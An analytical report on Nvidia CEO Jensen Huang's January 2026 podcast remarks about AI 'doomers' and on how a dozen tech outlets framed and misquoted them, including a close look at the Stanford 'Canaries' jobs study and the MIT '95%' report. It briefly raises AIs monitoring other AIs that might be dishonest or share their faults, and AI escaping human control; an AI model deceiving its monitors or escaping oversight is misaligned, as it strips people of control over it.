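# Reactions to Jensen Huang's January 2026 Remarks on AI "Doomers"

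## What did Jensen Huang say, and where?

In January 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, said on the technology podcast No Priors that "very well respected people" had done damage by painting a "doomer narrative" about artificial intelligence. The episode, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the "AI Bubble" Narrative* (2026), came out on 8 January and runs for an hour and sixteen minutes. The passage on doomers and regulation lasts between five and six minutes. News outlets in several countries reported the remarks within days, and AI safety advocates, commentators and other AI executives have argued with them, or with the view behind them, ever since.

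"Doomer" is a usually dismissive word for someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe. Huang extends it to people who forecast mass unemployment. People who fear an AI catastrophe tend to speak more narrowly of catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or permanent ruin. Huang did not separate the two on the podcast, where he used the phrase "end of the world".

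### The guest, the hosts and the date

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 to make chips that speed up computer graphics, according to the notes for *The Computing Platform Underlying AI, with Jensen Huang* (2023), his first appearance on No Priors. The same chips also worked well for training and running AI models, and Huang bet the company on that use when, according to the Hoover Institution, no one else did. Nvidia's processors came to dominate the market with almost no competition. When the podcast came out, the company's shares were worth about $4.5 trillion, the highest market value in the world according to Insider Gaming's *Nvidia CEO Says AI "Doomer Narrative" Is "Hurtful" To The Industry*.

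Huang likes to describe Nvidia as a platform. In *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, a conversation at the Washington think tank CSIS, he said that Nvidia doesn't build self-driving cars or discover drugs, but works with every company that does. Nvidia has a similar relationship with frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models and need enormous numbers of chips.

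Both hosts invest in the industry they cover. Sarah Guo founded Conviction, an investment firm for AI software companies, and according to No Priors, Elad Gil has invested in more than 40 companies now each worth at least $1 billion. Huang had been their guest twice before, most recently in No Priors' *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on AI Chip Design, Scaling Data Centers* (2024). The interview was friendly throughout, and at one point Huang cited the hosts' own investments in cybersecurity as evidence that the industry was making AI safer.

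They recorded the conversation in late 2025. It opens with greetings of "Happy Hanukkah", "Merry Christmas" and "Happy New Year coming up". Huang also mentions a model in Nvidia's Nemotron family that the company had "just announced", and NVIDIA (2025) announced Nemotron 3 on 15 December. No Priors' *The 2026 AI Forecast* (2025), an episode from 19 December, already included a prediction from him, though he might have recorded that separately. Mid-December is the most likely date, and in any case the remarks can't have been a response to anything that happened in January.

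### Jobs and "god AI"

Gil brought up doom before Huang did. A few minutes in, he said that the people pushing AI forward were often the most pessimistic about it, which he found odd, and he asked Huang about fears over employment. Huang answered by distinguishing the tasks in a job from its purpose, using radiology as his example. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, had predicted years earlier that AI would take over the field and hospitals would no longer need radiologists. Huang said that AI did spread through radiology, but the number of radiologists rose. He explained that radiologists study scans in order to diagnose disease, and a hospital that gets through more scans can treat more patients and hire more doctors. As an exception, he later said that programmers who only write code to someone else's instructions may lose their work to AI.

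"God AI" came up in a discussion of open source AI. Huang had been urging policymakers to protect what he calls open source AI, which in practice mostly means open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. One of the hosts, apparently Guo, raised the opposing view that a single company will end up with one model that does everything, and that America should not hand such a "crown jewel" to other countries.

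PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* quotes Huang as saying, "I guess someday we will have God AI," but he put that day on "biblical" or "galactic" scales. By god AI he meant a system that understands human language and the "languages" of genomes, molecules, proteins and physics, "all supremely well". He did not think any company believed it was anywhere near building one, and he saw no researcher with a reasonable ability to do so.

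Huang then said that AI is "the next computer industry" and that no industry or nation can do without computers, so the world cannot put everything off until a god AI arrives. He argued that expecting such a system leads to the absurd conclusion that policies and even governments are pointless, because it would be clever enough to get around any rule. He called the notion unhelpful and "too extreme", and asked for common sense. A listener who took the prospect seriously could instead conclude that governments should act before such a system exists, but neither host raised this.

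God AI would be far more capable than the two kinds of AI most often discussed in debates about AI risk. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI about as capable as an educated person across most mental work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds people at most mental work, but it need not know everything. Neither term comes up in the interview, and Huang's forecast about god AI includes no date for either. Someone could agree with his forecast and still expect AGI within a few years.

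### The "doomer narrative" and its motives

Gil then described 2025 as a year of extreme claims, such as that nobody will be able to work again, that god AI will solve every problem, and that open source ought to stop. Huang's reply produced most of the headlines. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* quotes him calling this "extremely hurtful, frankly", and then describing the damage done with "very well-respected people who have painted a doomer narrative".

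Huang almost certainly said the first three words, "Extremely hurtful, frankly", although the machine-made transcript of No Priors puts them at the end of Gil's turn and starts Huang's in the middle of a sentence. Gizmodo, Insider Gaming and Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* all attribute the phrase to Huang, and it leads directly into his next sentence. The transcript has the same mistake where Gil asks whether Tesla and other established companies will win in robotics. It puts the start of Huang's answer ("They will be one of the leader") in Gil's turn and only the end ("and surely a major one") in Huang's. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's CEO Says You Shouldn't Talk Bad About AI*, wrongly credits Huang with Gil's preceding sentence as well, about how important it was "to have this conversation".

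Huang turned the exchange to an "end of the world narrative" and a "science fiction narrative", though none of the claims on Gil's list was about AI killing anyone. He said these narratives didn't help people, the industry, society or governments. He named no one, but Zuhair guessed that he meant Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The guess is reasonable, since the two had quarrelled in public before. In June 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says* (Nolan, 2025) reported on that quarrel.

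Huang was most bothered that people in government were listening to warnings about AI. He said many of them are not at ease with the technology, and when "PhDs of this and CEOs of that" come to them with visions of the end of the world, one has to ask what those speakers intend. PC Gamer and Gizmodo both quote him asking why such people were talking to governments "to create regulations to suffocate startups".

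Gil asked Huang whether he meant regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they are meant to restrain, for example by shutting out smaller rivals. Huang said he could not guess what these people had in mind, but that regulatory capture was "the concern". He then said companies should not ask governments to regulate other companies. He called the intentions of those who do "clearly deeply conflicted" and not completely in society's best interest, because they are chief executives and "obviously they're advocating for themselves".

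Huang declined to name a motive, but a few sentences later he more or less supplied one. His reason covers the chief executives he had complained about, who speak for their companies, but not the researchers with PhDs, who may not work for any AI company. He gave no separate reason to distrust the researchers. He returned to the suspicion when discussion turned to costs, saying that some of the stories about how expensive it is to train AI serve to scare everyone else out of the market.

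### Safety through progress

Huang next argued that fast progress and safety go together. He recalled that two years earlier, people had wanted to slow the industry down. It sped up instead, and in his view the gains went into making AI more useful and accurate. He listed "grounding" (tying a model's answers to checkable facts), reasoning and research as examples.

He then said that the first part of a product's safety is that it works as advertised. With a car, he said, the first question is whether it runs properly 99.999% of the time, and only later whether somebody might jump in and "use it as a missile". He thought the industry still had "so much work to do" over the next ten years to make AI work as advertised. This definition puts reliability ahead of deliberate misuse, so an AI that works very reliably for someone with bad aims would meet the first requirement.

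The last step in Huang's argument concerned cost. He said people assume that AI will become dangerous as it becomes cheap, but "it's exactly the opposite". If running an AI costs almost nothing, he argued, then so does running others to watch it, and one AI might have "millions of AIs" monitoring it. He was thinking of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps instead of only answering questions, and he expected each agent to work surrounded by others monitoring it. A little later he said that he would not be surprised if the cost of generating a token, the small chunk of text or other data that a model produces at each step, fell a billionfold in ten years. He did not say what would ensure that the monitoring AIs were honest, or what would happen if they shared the faults of the AI they monitored.

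Huang had said much of this a few weeks before in an interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan. Ticong (2025) reported in *AI Is Becoming Safer, Not Scarier, Nvidia CEO Tells Joe Rogan* that Huang called an AI takeover "extremely unlikely" and said that new computing power was going into accuracy and self-correction. He also used the radiology example and told Rogan that powerful AIs would check one another, much as cybersecurity teams share what they learn about attacks.

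### The concession

The subject came up again about half an hour after the doomer passage, while they were discussing energy. Gil repeated a friend's saying that doomers sound smart at dinner parties while optimists drive humanity forward. Huang agreed, but said it was "too simplistic" to treat everything the doomers say as irrelevant, because "a lot of very sensible things are being said". He added that calling optimists naive was just as simplistic.

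He did not say which of the doomers' points he found sensible, and neither host asked. His concession was therefore rather vague, but it shows that he did not dismiss every warning about AI. He was milder here than in July 2026, when he told Axios that talk of the end of humanity was "complete nonsense" (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026).

Huang restated his complaint as one about balance. He said that when 90% of the messaging is about doom and the end of the world, it scares people away from investments that would make AI safer, more productive and more useful. He gave no source for the 90%, which sounds more like a figure of speech than a measurement. His argument does not depend on the exact number, but it does require both that the warnings hold back investment and that this investment would have gone into safety. He supported the second point only by analogy, saying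 that his car is safer than one from fifty years ago because it has better technology. He offered no support for the first, and earlier in the same interview he had praised the industry for investing "very aggressively" in the years since people called for a slowdown.

Toward the end, he summed up his view by saying that one of the best ways to keep people safe is to advance the technology quickly. An Nvidia spokesperson declined to elaborate when Business Insider asked about the interview, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026).

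## How did the press frame the remarks?

Most of the outlets that reported on the podcast in January 2026 cover computer hardware or video games, and many of their readers knew Nvidia as a maker of graphics cards long before it became an AI company. The writers worked mainly from the recording or from one another's articles. The twelve articles in the table below contain no original interviews, and none quotes a researcher or campaigner who works on AI safety.

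### How the story spread

Much of the later coverage seems to draw on Business Insider's report. In the extract on Slashdot, a site where readers submit and discuss technology news, Huang counts "the battle of narratives" between pessimists and optimists among his main lessons of 2025. The extract puts his concession to the doomers before the line about damage. PC Gamer credits Business Insider. *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*, by midian182, a staff writer at the technology site TechSpot, includes the same battle and concession in the same order. Landymore's *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*, at the science and technology site Futurism, credits TechSpot but quotes more of the concession than TechSpot did, so he must have had a fuller source as well. Windows Central's *NVIDIA CEO says the AI "doomer narrative" blocks investments*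 names only the podcast but makes the same points.

Other articles go back to Tom's Hardware. TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'* credits it, and Insider Gaming quotes Huang with the same small changes to his wording that appear elsewhere. Tom's Guide's *'People have painted a doomer narrative'* closely follows Zuhair's article for the hardware site Wccftech, including the odd remark that the people pushing the narrative "aren't ordinary people". TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang wants the AI doom and gloom to stop* cites the YouTube video as its source, but its main quotation begins with the same added "It's" as Gizmodo's. A second article on the Microsoft-focused site Windows Central, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says "God AI" could exist someday*, started from a post on X.

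These borrowings largely determined whether readers heard about Huang's concession. Four of the twelve articles include it, and all four either credit Business Insider or an outlet that resembles it, or repeat Business Insider's phrases. The other eight may have left it out because it came much later in the interview than the accusation. TweakTown tells its readers to skip to 23:54 for "the full conversation", and anyone who started there and stopped when the topic changed would have heard the accusation but not the concession.

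| Outlet | Country | Headline (shortened) | Leading remark | Nvidia's interest? | Concession? | AI safety voice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC Gamer | UK/US | "…right after saying 'I guess someday we will have God AI'" | Damage from doomers, set against god AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| TechSpot | US | "…relentless negativity around AI is hurting society…" | Doomer narrative is "not helpful" | Yes | Yes | No |
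| Landymore, Futurism | US | "…Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI" | Doomer narrative is "not helpful" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Windows Central, on doomers | UK/US | "…'doomer narrative' blocks investments…" | Negativity holds back safer AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Windows Central, on god AI | UK/US | "…'God AI' could exist someday…" | God AI may come "someday" | Yes, as a question | No | No |
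| Tom's Hardware | UK/US | "…'god AI' is a myth…" | God AI is far away | No | No | No |
| TechRadar | UK/US | "'Don't be a doomer'… we should all just relax" | Nobody can build god AI | No | No | No |
| Insider Gaming | Unclear | "…'Doomer Narrative' Is 'Hurtful' To The Industry" | Negativity is "hurtful" | Market value only | No | No |
| Gizmodo | US | "…Begging You to Stop Being So Negative…" | Doomers did "a lot of damage" | Yes | No | No |
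| TweakTown | Australia | "…wants the AI doom and gloom to stop…" | Doomer narrative is "extremely hurtful" | No | No | No |
| Zuhair, Wccftech | Unclear | "…You Shouldn't Talk Bad About AI…" | Doomers have bad intentions | No | No | No |
| Tom's Guide | UK/US | "…we shouldn't talk badly about AI…" | Critics don't serve society | Its role as supplier | No | No |

The six UK/US entries all come from Future, a British publisher with a large American business. Future did not impose a common line, as one of its sites told readers to relax about god AI while another called Huang's mention of it a wild prediction.

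### Relaying him straight

Judging by Slashdot's extract, Business Insider added the least framing to Huang's remarks. It reported both his complaint and his concession, and asked Nvidia about them.

TweakTown attempts something similar in a shorter article. It ties the interview to CES, the Las Vegas trade show where Huang presented Nvidia's new Vera Rubin computing platform, and quotes three of his remarks. For the opposing view, it cites only unnamed "experts" who worry about ruined lives and surveillance. The summary at the top credits Huang with urging "a balanced view", but the article never quotes the passage in which he did. It repeats his suspicion of other people's motives but doesn't mention how Nvidia earns its money. The tone is neutral enough, but someone who read only this article would get one side of the argument.

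TechSpot quotes Huang at greater length, but its report isn't entirely neutral. It remarks at the start that such a view is hardly surprising from the man whose hardware powers the AI industry, and it becomes openly sceptical by the end.

### Who the doomers were supposed to be

Huang had complained about well-respected people with PhDs or company titles who describe the end of the world to governments. Many headlines presented this as a request to everybody. Gizmodo said he was "begging you" to be less negative, and Landymore's headline described him as addressing "everyone". VCPost's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Urges People to Stop Talking About AI's Potential* (2026) went further, claiming he wanted people to stop discussing the technology's harms at all.

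There is some basis for this framing. Huang called the "doomer" message hurtful and unhelpful, so he presumably wants to hear less of it. But he was complaining about experts who lobby officials, which is different from telling members of the public to keep their worries to themselves. The second version makes a more irritating story and makes readers more likely to take the remarks personally.

The publications also disagreed about who the experts were. Tom's Hardware describes Huang as attacking "influencers", which suggests people with large online followings, and TechRadar has "influencers and commentators". Insider Gaming says he was responding to the general public as well as prominent figures. These versions mostly leave out the PhDs and chief executives, along with the reason they bothered Huang, which was that he thought they had influence over regulation.

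The coverage became just as vague about what the doom was. Tom's Guide explains the doomer narrative mainly as the claim that AI will put large numbers of people out of work. Gizmodo's version ranges from lost jobs to an expanding surveillance state, and Insider Gaming adds AI's ability to produce believable falsehoods. Huang is partly to blame because he used the word loosely himself, but the coverage still put nearly every objection to AI under one label.

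This framing made Huang's remarks easier to rebut. Gizmodo objects that he has no solution for entry-level workers shut out of jobs, for misinformation and abuse, or for the mental health problems that AI makes worse. His optimism doesn't answer these serious complaints, but they don't show whether the people who warn of human extinction are right.

### God AI as a myth, a comfort and a prophecy

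Writers framed Huang's few sentences on god AI in very different ways. Tom's Hardware stressed how far off it was and called it a myth, which is a little stronger than what he said, since he allowed that it might come "someday".

TechRadar presented the same material as reassuring, under a headline that nobody has "any reasonable ability" to create god AI, "so we should all just relax". The advice to relax was the site's own; Huang, as quoted, said the world should get on with building and using AI in the meantime. The inference is also weak, because lesser systems could be dangerous even if nobody can build god AI. TechRadar adds that many AI tools have had little measurable effect on business, but this casts doubt on AI's usefulness without showing that it is safe.

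TechRadar's framing of Huang varied between articles. *8 wild quotes from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's latest interview*, published after the January article, presents him as an example of how disconnected AI leaders are from the real world and calls that disconnection dangerous.

Windows Central focuses on Huang's suggestion that god AI may arrive someday. It calls the remark "one of the wildest AI predictions yet" and asks whether it is a genuine warning or corporate myth-making in support of Nvidia's dominance. Huang's other quotes in the article weaken that framing. He says that god AI will not show up next week or next year and that no researcher can make it. He concedes only, with an "I guess", that it may happen in the very distant future.

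The article then compares him with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who warned that AGI was close and that society was not ready, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected AGI's arrival to have surprisingly little effect on society. It adds a warning from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Gates is the closest any of the twelve articles comes to a voice of caution, although he was not responding to Huang and does not work on AI safety. The comparison also gives the false impression that god AI is another name for AGI.

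Kevin Okemwa wrote both Windows Central articles, one of which presents Huang as trying to calm people's fears about AI and the other as adding to them. Each recognisably describes part of the interview, which suggests that the framing depended heavily on which sentence a writer started from.

PC Gamer presented the two parts of Huang's remarks as a contradiction. Its headline has him criticising the doomers "right after" saying that god AI would exist someday. The joke relies on "god AI" sounding like something a doomer would say, but the two positions are consistent, since a person can believe that an all-knowing machine may exist in some remote age and also think that talk of imminent doom does harm. The article is fairer than its headline. It gives the galactic timescale, notes that "even Huang has his doubts", and puts his concession to the doomers directly under the headline, a more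 prominent place than any other article gave it.

PC Gamer also covered his optimism about work in more detail than most outlets. Huang told the hosts that factories already lack workers and that robots would create a large repair industry. He said that nothing would please him more than if none of Nvidia's software engineers had to write code, because their purpose was to solve problems and there were plenty left to find.

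Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, took a much calmer tone in its English-language report on Huang's "god AI" remarks. It explained the term, stressed that such a system remains theoretical, and contrasted this with "many media portrayals". It then discussed Nvidia's place in the AI boom. The opening does not mention the doomers, and Huang comes across as a businessman answering a speculative question.

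### Money and hurt feelings

The most hostile articles dwell on what Huang stands to gain. Gizmodo opens by noting that his fortune has grown by nearly $100 billion since the AI boom began, and closes with the suspicion that he is "padding his bottom line". Landymore writes of keeping "the gravy train going". PC Gamer says more mildly, near the start, that it is in Nvidia's interest for the world to be "all in" on AI. Windows Central ends by noting that Nvidia has deals with several leading AI laboratories.

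Whether or not the charge is sound, it was relevant, because Huang had just questioned other people's motives. None of the articles mentions that the two No Priors hosts who interviewed him invest in AI companies. That might help explain why nobody on the programme put the charge to him.

In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams "doomsday" AI narratives*, written for the Berlin-based technology site Dataconomy, Çelebi (2026) says beneath the headline that Huang suspects "rival tech leaders" of wanting heavy regulation out of self-interest rather than concern for safety. This is a fair summary of his complaint, apart from the word "rival". The frontier developers are among Nvidia's most important customers, which puts Huang in a stranger position than if he were criticising competitors.

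The other common explanation was that Huang was thin-skinned. Insider Gaming put the word "hurtful" in its headline and began by saying that Huang "wants everyone to stop being so negative". In context, he was describing damage to the industry, society and governments, though "hurtful" was his word and does sound like a complaint about feelings. The site connected the story to the Indie Game Awards' recent decision to strip the video game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* of its Game of the Year award over the use of generative AI. The article presented players' anger about AI in that game as part of the same divide, though those players were probably not thinking about existential risk.

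Two of the harshest writers share some of Huang's suspicion of doomers. Gizmodo grants that regulatory capture is "a real risk" and says AI companies use warnings about society-wide danger as marketing, because they make the companies' products look powerful. Landymore thinks Huang had "a good point" when he accused Amodei of scaring people to make Anthropic look uniquely responsible, and adds that apocalyptic warnings tend to distract from more ordinary problems. Both writers object to Huang's optimism and his money, but neither defends the people he attacked.

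The absence of AI safety voices therefore mattered even in articles critical of Huang. Readers could learn from them that he was rich, that AI threatened jobs and that his critics might be self-interested too, but not why a serious researcher might think AI could end in catastrophe.

Gizmodo cites a Wall Street Journal report that Silicon Valley companies had put more than $100 million into political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. This supports the general idea that AI money buys influence, but the money was for pro-AI messaging, whereas Huang had been complaining about companies that ask for more regulation.

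### Huang against Amodei

Zuhair presented the remarks as an attack on one man. A subheading reads that Huang "throws shade on the likes of Anthropic's Amodei", though Zuhair acknowledges in the article that Huang named nobody.

Several other writers also linked the remarks to Amodei, with varying confidence. Tom's Guide says that Huang singled out no one, then offers Amodei as the most notable critic in the industry. TechSpot says that Huang "appeared to reference" Amodei and recounts their earlier disputes. In 2025 Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20%, and Huang had publicly disagreed. They had also clashed over American limits on chip exports to China. Anthropic cited smugglers who hid chips in fake pregnant bellies or packed them with live lobsters, and Nvidia denied that this had happened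 to its chips. Windows Central was the least careful, saying in one sentence both that Huang didn't point fingers and that he "blatantly dismissed" Amodei's claims about jobs.

Amodei may well be one of the chief executives Huang had in mind, but Huang also complained about people with PhDs. None of the articles suggests anyone else as a target. Leaving out the academics and independent researchers who had warned of catastrophe makes the disagreement look like a feud between two companies with different things to sell.

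That picture also divides the industry too neatly. Tom's Guide places Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI in the optimistic camp with Huang, but in 2023 Altman signed a Center for AI Safety statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone can expect AI to do a lot of good and still be a doomer in Huang's sense.

Zuhair also deserves credit for being the only one of the twelve to quote Huang's argument that safety begins with a product working as advertised. None of the twelve reported his prediction about AIs monitoring one another. Gizmodo complained that Huang didn't explain how more investment makes people safer, but didn't tell its readers that he had at least tried.

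### Microsoft and "slop"

Two outlets treated Huang as the latest in a line of executives who were tired of hearing AI criticised. Windows Central begins by noting that the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster chose "slop", meaning low-quality digital content mass-produced by AI, as its word of the year for 2025. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then wrote a blog post hoping people would move on from arguing about slop. Critics of how much AI Microsoft was adding to its products responded with the nickname "Microslop". The article says Huang had now "entered the chat".

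TechSpot makes the comparison at the end and adds Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI group, who had called public criticism of AI "mind-blowing" in November. It responds to all three men by citing an estimate that more than a fifth of YouTube's feed is slop and by pointing to the growing number of people who lose their jobs to AI. It concludes that the negativity won't disappear just because it hurts "a few executives' feelings".

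The comparison between Nadella and Huang is fair as a description of mood, since rich men with a great deal invested in AI were asking for a friendlier reception within a few months of one another. But the two were answering nearly opposite criticisms. People who complain about slop think AI produces too much rubbish, while people who fear a catastrophe think it may become capable enough to escape human control. Someone can hold both opinions, but better AI would partly answer the first complaint and might make the second more urgent.

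The comparison also leaves out the political purpose of Huang's remarks. Nadella was asking people to change how they talked about a product, while Huang was objecting to regulation and to the people who had been asking officials for it.

### Readers' comments

Comments on technology websites come from a self-selected group and are only anecdotal. On Slashdot, one of the most highly rated comments paraphrased Huang's complaint as "It's not helpful to me to deny me more money." Another reader asked how much more investment he could want after about $200 billion in a year, and somebody answered that this was less than 1% of American output. One commenter said that calling a view science fiction was a way to avoid arguing with it. Another replied that forecasts of AI doom had no objective foundation either, and a third pointed to the many species that humans have wiped out because they were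 inconvenient. The Tom's Hardware article doesn't mention Nvidia's interest, but readers commenting on it did, saying that Huang would "say anything" to keep the share price rising. One of them thought that an AI takeover was extremely unlikely but listed four other possible disasters, including a world war started by a fault in an AI-controlled weapon and the accidental creation of a deadly virus.

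## Did the coverage report him accurately?

Nearly every outlet quoted Huang's central complaint correctly, with small differences in wording from the No Priors transcript. Most of the real mistakes are in the journalists' own descriptions of whom he was criticising, what he wanted and what he had conceded.

The transcript also has errors. It credits some words to the wrong speaker and omits "I guess someday" and "I think we've done a lot of damage", two of the most quoted phrases in the interview. Several outlets quote both phrases with the same wording, so Huang almost certainly said them. A phrase that appears in only one article is less certain.

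### From the podcast to Tom's Hardware to TechRadar

Efosa Udinmwen's TechRadar article credits Tom's Hardware, where Aaron Klotz had written about the podcast. Every genuine quotation Udinmwen uses is in Klotz's article, so he apparently worked from that rather than the recording.

| Subject | Podcast | Tom's Hardware | TechRadar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people Huang criticised | "very well respected people", "PhDs", "CEOs" | "influencers" | "influencers and commentators" |
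| God AI | The idea is "unhelpful" and "too extreme" | He "does not desire" it to exist | He "made it clear" that he does not want it |
| "Don't be a doomer" | Absent | Absent | In the headline, as a quotation |
| "AI immigrants" | Absent | A remark from "last week" | One of his examples, with no date |
| Stanford study | Absent | Job listings fell 13% "due to AI" | "limited impact on job listings" |
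| "95%" report | A host raises it and Huang responds | 95% of AI implementations don't affect profit and loss | Many AI tools have little measurable effect |
| Meta's nuclear power plans | Absent | The writer's own addition | A contrast with Huang's views |

Tom's Hardware described Huang as firing shots at "influencers", which changed his meaning, because he had been talking about experts and chief executives. The same sentence quoted him on "very well respected people", so a careful reader could see that the description didn't fit. TechRadar added "commentators" and left out the quotation, so its readers had no way to notice the error.

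The claim that Huang does not want god AI to exist rests on an incomplete quotation. On the podcast he called the idea of a gigantic company, country or nation state "that has God AI" unhelpful. Klotz left out those four words, which makes Huang seem to object to gigantic companies in general. He was rejecting a picture of the future in which a single owner controls such a system, and he did not say whether he wanted anyone to build it. TechRadar partly restored his meaning by describing a system controlled by a company or nation, but it also stated the supposed wish more firmly. The difference matters because someone who did not want god AI to exist would have a reason to support limits on building it, whereas Huang was complaining about people who ask governments for regulation.

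The word "myth" in Klotz's headline came from the podcast, not from Huang. No Priors titled that part of the episode "The Myth of 'God AI' and Monolithic Models".

TechRadar has no such excuse for putting "Don't be a doomer" in quotation marks. The sentence isn't in the transcript, Klotz's article or even the body of TechRadar's article. It sums up Huang's mood well enough, but readers take quotation marks to mean that someone said the words.

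Huang did say "AI immigrants", but on another occasion. He used the phrase on 6 January, before 200 journalists and analysts at a session alongside CES, according to Malay Mail's *Nvidia CEO praises robots as 'AI immigrants'* (2026). Tom's Hardware had a reporter in the room, and its article *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says robots could be 'AI immigrants'* reports him saying that such robots could do factory work that people had perhaps decided not to do any more. Klotz kept the two occasions separate, while TechRadar merged them. The merger did little harm, because Huang had argued more plainly on the podcast that there are too few factory workers and truck drivers and that robots could fill the gap.

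TechRadar's last change went further. Klotz had ended by adding, in his own voice, that Meta planned to power its data centres with nuclear energy. TechRadar wrote that "even as" companies like Meta expanded in this way, Huang insisted that responsible development and realistic expectations matter more than hype. A reader would think Huang had doubts about the building boom. But on the podcast he said that everybody was "dying for capacity", that the country needed every form of energy, including nuclear, and that the talk of an AI bubble was too simplistic.

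### The Stanford study

The 13% figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper that Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University first released in August 2025. They measured employment, not job listings, using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, they found a 13% relative decline in employment, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm at once. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations stayed stable.

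Tom's Hardware had introduced the mistake months before the podcast. A Bloomberg story, published in the Los Angeles Times as *AI makes it harder for entry-level coders to find jobs, study says* (2025), correctly said that employment had dropped. Tom's Hardware's *AI is eating entry-level coding and customer service roles* drew on Bloomberg and mentioned payroll data just below the headline, but the headline said that "junior job listings" had fallen by 13%. In January Klotz repeated "job listings" but omitted both "junior" and the restriction to fields vulnerable to AI, so a decline among one group of young workers was presented as a decline in listings of every kind. TechRadar then more or less reversed the claim by reporting a "limited impact".

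The difference between job listings and employment matters. The latest revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites evidence that AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling, so listings could hold up while hiring fell.

TechRadar's wording does come close to another of the paper's results, apparently by luck. The revision shows no sign of economy-wide job losses. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment in the ADP sample grew by roughly 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

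Klotz's number was also slightly out of date, since Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) had put the decline at 16% in their November version. The newest figure is 19%, but it comes from a simpler calculation. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives roughly 0.81, so employment in the exposed group is about 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with the rest. On that measure the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has since widened by four percentage points rather than six.

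"Due to AI" was also too strong. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement* that they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. This evidence makes AI a plausible cause but does not establish that it is one.

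The study would have been a better challenge to Huang if the coverage had reported it accurately. His radiology example concerns an experienced profession, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. The losses are among people starting out, often in jobs like programming, where he had conceded that those who only code to instructions might be replaced.

### The "95%" report

Klotz's other statistic came from *MIT report*, a Fortune article in which Estrada (2025) wrote that the vast majority of companies' AI pilots had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. Her source was *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report found that 60% of organisations had investigated AI tools built for particular tasks, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had successfully put one to use.

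The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who went through the report in detail, compares this to saying that 95% of Tinder users have failing marriages when most of them haven't been on a date. A quarter of the organisations that tried a tool succeeded (5 out of every 20). Challapally and colleagues themselves describe their result as a 95% failure rate, so journalists didn't invent the error.

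"No impact on P&L" is also wrong because of how Challapally and colleagues defined success. They counted a tool as successful if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity, profit and loss, or both. Wiblin considers this a very high bar, since a project that broke even would fail it. The measure also relies on what people said about a tool rather than on company accounts, so the 25% isn't much more reliable than the 95%.

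The evidence is thin. Challapally and colleagues interviewed people from 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses, whereas Estrada gave the figures as 150 interviews and 350 employees. Wiblin thinks the successful 5% may be two or three companies. He also points out that all four authors work on the kind of AI agent technology the report recommends. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with 40% of organisations putting them to use, and workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used their own AI tools.

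Tom's Hardware cited the figure against Huang without mentioning that he had been asked about it and had answered. Near the end of the podcast, one of the hosts, apparently Gil, brought up an MIT study on disappointing results in large companies. Huang replied that such companies are the slowest to adopt new technology and that he would ask start-ups instead. His answer was weak because the start-ups he named, OpenEvidence and Cursor, sell AI products and are unlikely to call them useless.

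Klotz offered both statistics as evidence that AI works less well in practice than Huang suggests, but they don't fit together. If young programmers are losing their jobs because of AI, it must be doing some of their work.

### Smaller slips and larger exaggerations

Windows Central reported Huang as saying that god AI was not coming next week, next year or "even this decade". He ruled out only next week and next year. The reference to a decade comes from his next remark, that the whole world "needs to move forward next week, next year, next decade", which the same article quotes further down. Huang had put god AI on a "biblical" timescale, so he would presumably agree that it won't arrive by 2030. The error barely changes his view, but it turns a figure of speech into a dated forecast.

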